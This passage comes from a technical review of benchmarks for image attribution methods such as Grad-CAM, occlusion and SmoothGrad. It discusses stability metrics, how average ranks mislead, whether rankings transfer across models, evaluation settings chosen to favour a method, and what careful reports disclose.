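The medical results also depend on enlarged images. Standard MedMNIST v2 images are 28 pixels wide, and the study used interpolation to enlarge smaller images to 224 pixels. Interpolation adds no detail, and after a 28-pixel image is enlarged, occlusion's 10-by-10-pixel window is little more than one original pixel wide. Large differences between results on photographs and on these images may therefore come from resolution as well as medical content. The models also differed, since Kowsar and colleagues used separate versions trained or adapted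 for medical images.

The full score tables in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* differ from the summary. In the supplement, Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 4.50 instead of 2.67, which puts it second behind Guided Backprop at 3.83. It is still last on CT, with the worst insertion score on two of the three CT datasets and the worst deletion score on two, so Grad-CAM falls from near the top on ImageNet to the bottom on CT in both versions. SmoothGrad ranks first for CLIP on ImageNet in the summary but fifth in the supplement.

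The supplement also marks two medical datasets on which the ResNet-50 assigned almost every image to one class. On one of them, TissueMNIST, all 11 methods scored exactly 0.500 on the information-curve metric. Results like this give no information about the maps, but they still count toward the average ranks.

A gap of one or two places in average rank may not reflect a real difference between methods. Guided Backprop differs from the plain gradient only in how it passes signals back through ReLU units, which the standard CLIP and ViT models do not use, so the two methods should give the same maps on these models. Their insertion, deletion and information-curve scores on ImageNet are identical to three decimals for both models, yet their average ranks for CLIP on ImageNet are 7.50 and 5.83 in the summary.

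### Stable maps and faithful maps

One of the six metrics in this comparison, sensitivity, measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. For a map $A(x)$ and a small change $e$ of size at most $r$, it is

$$\mathrm{SENS} = \max_{\|e\| \le r} \left\| A(x + e) - A(x) \right\|$$

Lower values mean a more stable map. In practice, researchers make several random changes to the image, rerun the attribution method on each altered version and record the largest difference.

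An attribution map can be stable without being faithful. A program that always highlights the centre of the picture has a sensitivity of zero, even though it doesn't use the model. A faithful map may also have to change abruptly. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ has gradient $(1, 0)$ at $(1.00, 0.99)$, where the output depends only on the first variable. Raising the second variable by 0.02 makes it the larger one and changes the gradient to $(0, 1)$. A map that assigned 0.5 to each variable at both points would be more stable but wouldn't describe the function correctly at either.

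Occlusion had a sensitivity of 0.000 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the worst infidelity of the 11 methods, though its 0.090 was only slightly above the best score of 0.075. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the perfect stability to occlusion's fixed sliding window, but a fixed procedure still gives a different map when the model's outputs change. The same procedure had a sensitivity of 0.467 on the vision transformer, so the exact zero may be an artefact of the implementation.

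Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13 methods across eight architectures in *Does Explainability Transfer?* They found that attention rollout gave consistently stable maps but located objects poorly. Some of that stability may arise because attention rollout produces the same map for every class, so the map cannot react when the evidence for one class shifts.

An attribution map is still hard to trust if invisible noise changes it completely while the model's output and internal computation stay almost the same. Sensitivity to noise is therefore most informative alongside a check that the model's behaviour did not change.

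### What an average rank can hide

Averaging ranks puts metrics with different scales on the same footing, but it can make very different methods look alike. Suppose four metrics rank three methods as follows:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Infidelity | Sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |

A, B and C have the same average, although A and C are opposites and B is never best or worst. The average does not show that someone who needs stable maps should choose C.

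Counting one metric twice would also change the result. If the insertion column appeared again under another name, the averages would be 1.8 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.2 for C, and A would lead without any new evidence. The comparison by Kowsar and colleagues has a similar problem. It includes two versions of the information curve, one meant to measure confidence and the other accuracy, but in the supplement their scores are identical for every method and dataset. Grad-CAM's average rank of 4.50 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet comes from the ranks 1, 11, 1, 1, 3 and 10. Counting the duplicated metric once would make it 5.2.

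Ranks also discard the size of a difference. Guided Backprop's infidelity there is 0.080 and Grad-CAM's is 0.081, with standard deviations of 0.17 between images. Grad-CAM still ranks one place lower, as it would if the difference were large and reliable.

LATEC reports the standard deviation of the ranks alongside each average rank. On images, Integrated Gradients and an attention method based on LRP both had an average faithfulness rank of 7.5, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 6.0, respectively. The attention method ranked first on three of the 11 metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, so almost none of its ranks were close to its average. Klein and colleagues could run it only on the transformer, which may add to the differences.

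Meta-Rank uses pairwise wins instead of average ranks. If method $p$ beats method $q$ in a share $P$ of the test cases, their scores $\kappa$ should differ by

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

When one method beats another in 20 of 26 cases, that pair gives a score difference of $\log(20/6) \approx 1.2$. The leaderboard fits one score per method to all the pairs. Gradient × input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07, a gap that corresponds to winning about 56% of cases. Deconvolution was far behind at -3.97.

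Duan and colleagues hope that the biases of pixel removal partly cancel out over many test cases. That works only for biases that differ from case to case. If the way pixels are removed gives gradient × input an advantage in all 26 cases, adding up the results preserves that advantage.

### Whether rankings carry over to other models

The comparisons seem to contradict each other on this point. Duan and colleagues computed rank correlations between their test cases and called a correlation strong if it exceeded 0.8. Correlations were strong in only 2 of 18 comparisons between models, 5 of 18 between datasets, and none of the 9 between the two removal orders. Replacing removed pixels with ROAD's noisy averages did not help in the four cases they tried. Rankings were much more consistent between stages of one training run.

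Klein and colleagues concluded that rankings usually carry over between datasets and architectures. But Nishankar and colleagues concluded that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, and Kowsar and colleagues also found large changes.

Part of the conflict comes from how strictly each study defines agreement. With eight methods, a single swap between first and fourth place lowers the rank correlation to 0.79, which Meta-Rank no longer counts as strong. Several of its methods are also similar, such as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, and may swap places easily. LATEC combines many metrics, which reduces the effect of any one metric's peculiarities. It also includes methods that rank low almost everywhere on images, such as LIME, which makes the rankings look more alike.

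The studies agree more closely about Grad-CAM. Klein and colleagues name Grad-CAM and related methods as an exception to their rule, because the last layer represents different things in different architectures. In a pointing test with bounding boxes, Nishankar and colleagues found that these methods did well on convolutional networks and most transformers, but poorly on transformers with a simplified form of attention. The methods lost much of their advantage when the test used exact object masks instead of boxes.

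In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested metrics on eight datasets and found that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. Metrics meant to measure the same quality also seemed to measure different ones. They recommend running a small benchmark for each intended use instead of relying on a general ranking.

### Choosing settings to choose the winner

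Even one metric on one model can produce different winners, depending on the settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* how someone could exploit this. They compared LRP, the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, in a deletion test where a lower score is better. They varied only common settings, which gave 18 combinations: three region sizes, three replacements for the deleted regions (two kinds of noise, or blur) and whether to rescale the maps first.

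They then searched these for the settings that most favoured a chosen method over the others, applying the same settings to every method each time. The table gives the results for PneumoniaMNIST, a chest X-ray dataset.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (usual settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
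| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method can be made to win, though Kernel SHAP wins by only 0.40. On handwritten digits, the gradient wins under the usual settings, but a search over settings could make LRP beat it. On clothing images and ImageNet, the gradient stayed first, though the search greatly reduced its lead on ImageNet. The ImageNet test used only 100 images and one network, a ResNet-18.

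Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for settings that improve one method's score without regard to the others. This lowered LRP's score on handwritten digits from 25.20 to 7.86, where lower is better. The drop probably overstates the improvement, because the scores appear to be sums over the steps of the test. Removing larger regions takes fewer steps, which lowers the sum even if the map is no better. Changes in which method scores best are better evidence that the settings matter.

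The proposed remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank, averages each method's rank over every reasonable combination of settings, with 0 for the best. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The gradient had ranked first on three of the four datasets under the usual settings, so averaging over settings changes the conclusion. The ImageNet results are puzzling because the gradient ranked first there under all four settings with published scores, yet it has the worst mean rank.

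The remedy takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable, because including several similar kinds of noise, for example, would give noise more weight. Picard and colleagues also showed that two replacement values can measure different things, so averaging over them hides real differences. A more robust test may be better where one is available. IDSDS, which deletes one patch at a time from a fine-tuned network, gave nearly the same ranking whether the deleted patches were replaced with black, noise or blur.

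### Quantus and tests of the metrics

Many comparisons rely on Quantus, an open-source toolkit that implements published metrics under one interface. It sorts them into six groups:

- faithfulness, such as deletion;
- robustness, such as sensitivity;
- localisation, such as the pointing game;
- complexity, or how concentrated a map is;
- randomisation, or whether the map changes when the model's weights do;
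- axiomatic metrics, which check formal properties such as whether the scores add up to the output.

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for multimodal attention-based models, adopts the same groups. Shared code removes some accidental differences between studies, but researchers still choose the settings, so two studies can use Quantus correctly and rank different methods first.

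*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a tool for testing the metrics that evaluate explanations. In its opening example, a small network classifies handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, and the plain gradient ranks first or last of three explanation methods depending on the faithfulness metric. Without a ground truth for the explanation maps, nobody can check directly which metric is right.

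MetaQuantus tests evaluation metrics for two kinds of failure by changing the image or the network's weights. If the change is too slight to alter the prediction, a reliable metric should give similar results. Its results should change when the change to the image or weights is large enough to disrupt the prediction. The model's output can be used to check how strong each change was.

These tests can expose a bad metric or help choose settings, but they cannot prove that a metric measures faithfulness, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge. A score that only followed the model's confidence could meet both conditions, since confidence barely moves after a slight change and may fall sharply after a disruptive one. This matters for deletion scores, which depend partly on confidence. Spoiled maps, which F-Fidelity used, and cases with known answers test the metric more directly because researchers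 know which map should score higher.

### Where the kinds of evidence agree and clash

Both the removal tests and the planted patches in M4 indicate that common attribution maps contain real information about a model. Some methods also do poorly in both kinds of test. Deconvolution came last in Meta-Rank by a wide margin, and it had already done worse than LRP in the early tests by Samek and colleagues.

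Evaluations of Guided Backprop give differing results. In the supplement by Kowsar and colleagues, it has the best average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although it ranks only second to fifth on the six individual metrics. But Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly changed when they randomised a network's weights. Both results can be correct, because none of the six metrics tests whether a map depends on what the network learned.

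Grad-CAM's performance also varies with the metric and the benchmark. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Its broad maps restore enough of the object to raise the model's confidence quickly, but they do not identify the pixels whose removal lowers it most. Grad-CAM also did well when Yang and Kim compared two classifiers on the same pasted objects, but it did very badly on CLEVR-XAI, where the network treats positions differently.

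Results differ on how much SmoothGrad helps. Hooker and colleagues found a very large improvement from its squared version when they retrained networks on altered images, but Klein and colleagues found no substantial improvement in faithfulness or stability from SmoothGrad or VarGrad. The two studies measure different things, since Klein and colleagues' metrics mostly use the original network, whereas retraining rewards maps that remove whole objects.

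### What a careful report discloses

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* is a good example of detailed reporting. It gives the replacement colour for each dataset, the number of pixels removed at a time, the random seeds and the version of Quantus that its code reproduces. Møller and colleagues repeat their faithfulness test with a second way of altering pixels, and add checks of stability and of dependence on the model's weights. To let readers judge a ranking of attribution methods, a report should include:

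- the exact model and the output being explained, such as a logit, a probability or CLIP's similarity to a particular text;
- how the researchers chose and resized the images, and whether they left out misclassified ones;
- the replacement value, region size, removal order and number of steps, and any rescaling of the maps or curves;
- how they chose the settings of each attribution method, and whether they used the test images to do so;
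- the results for a random order and for a simple map that ignores the model;
- every metric's score and its uncertainty, with any average shown separately.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that researchers should report disagreements between metrics as results. Knowing that a method wins on insertion but loses on deletion helps a reader choose a method for a particular purpose. Settings that researchers tried but did not report matter too, because a winner selected from 18 combinations is weaker evidence than one from a test fixed in advance.
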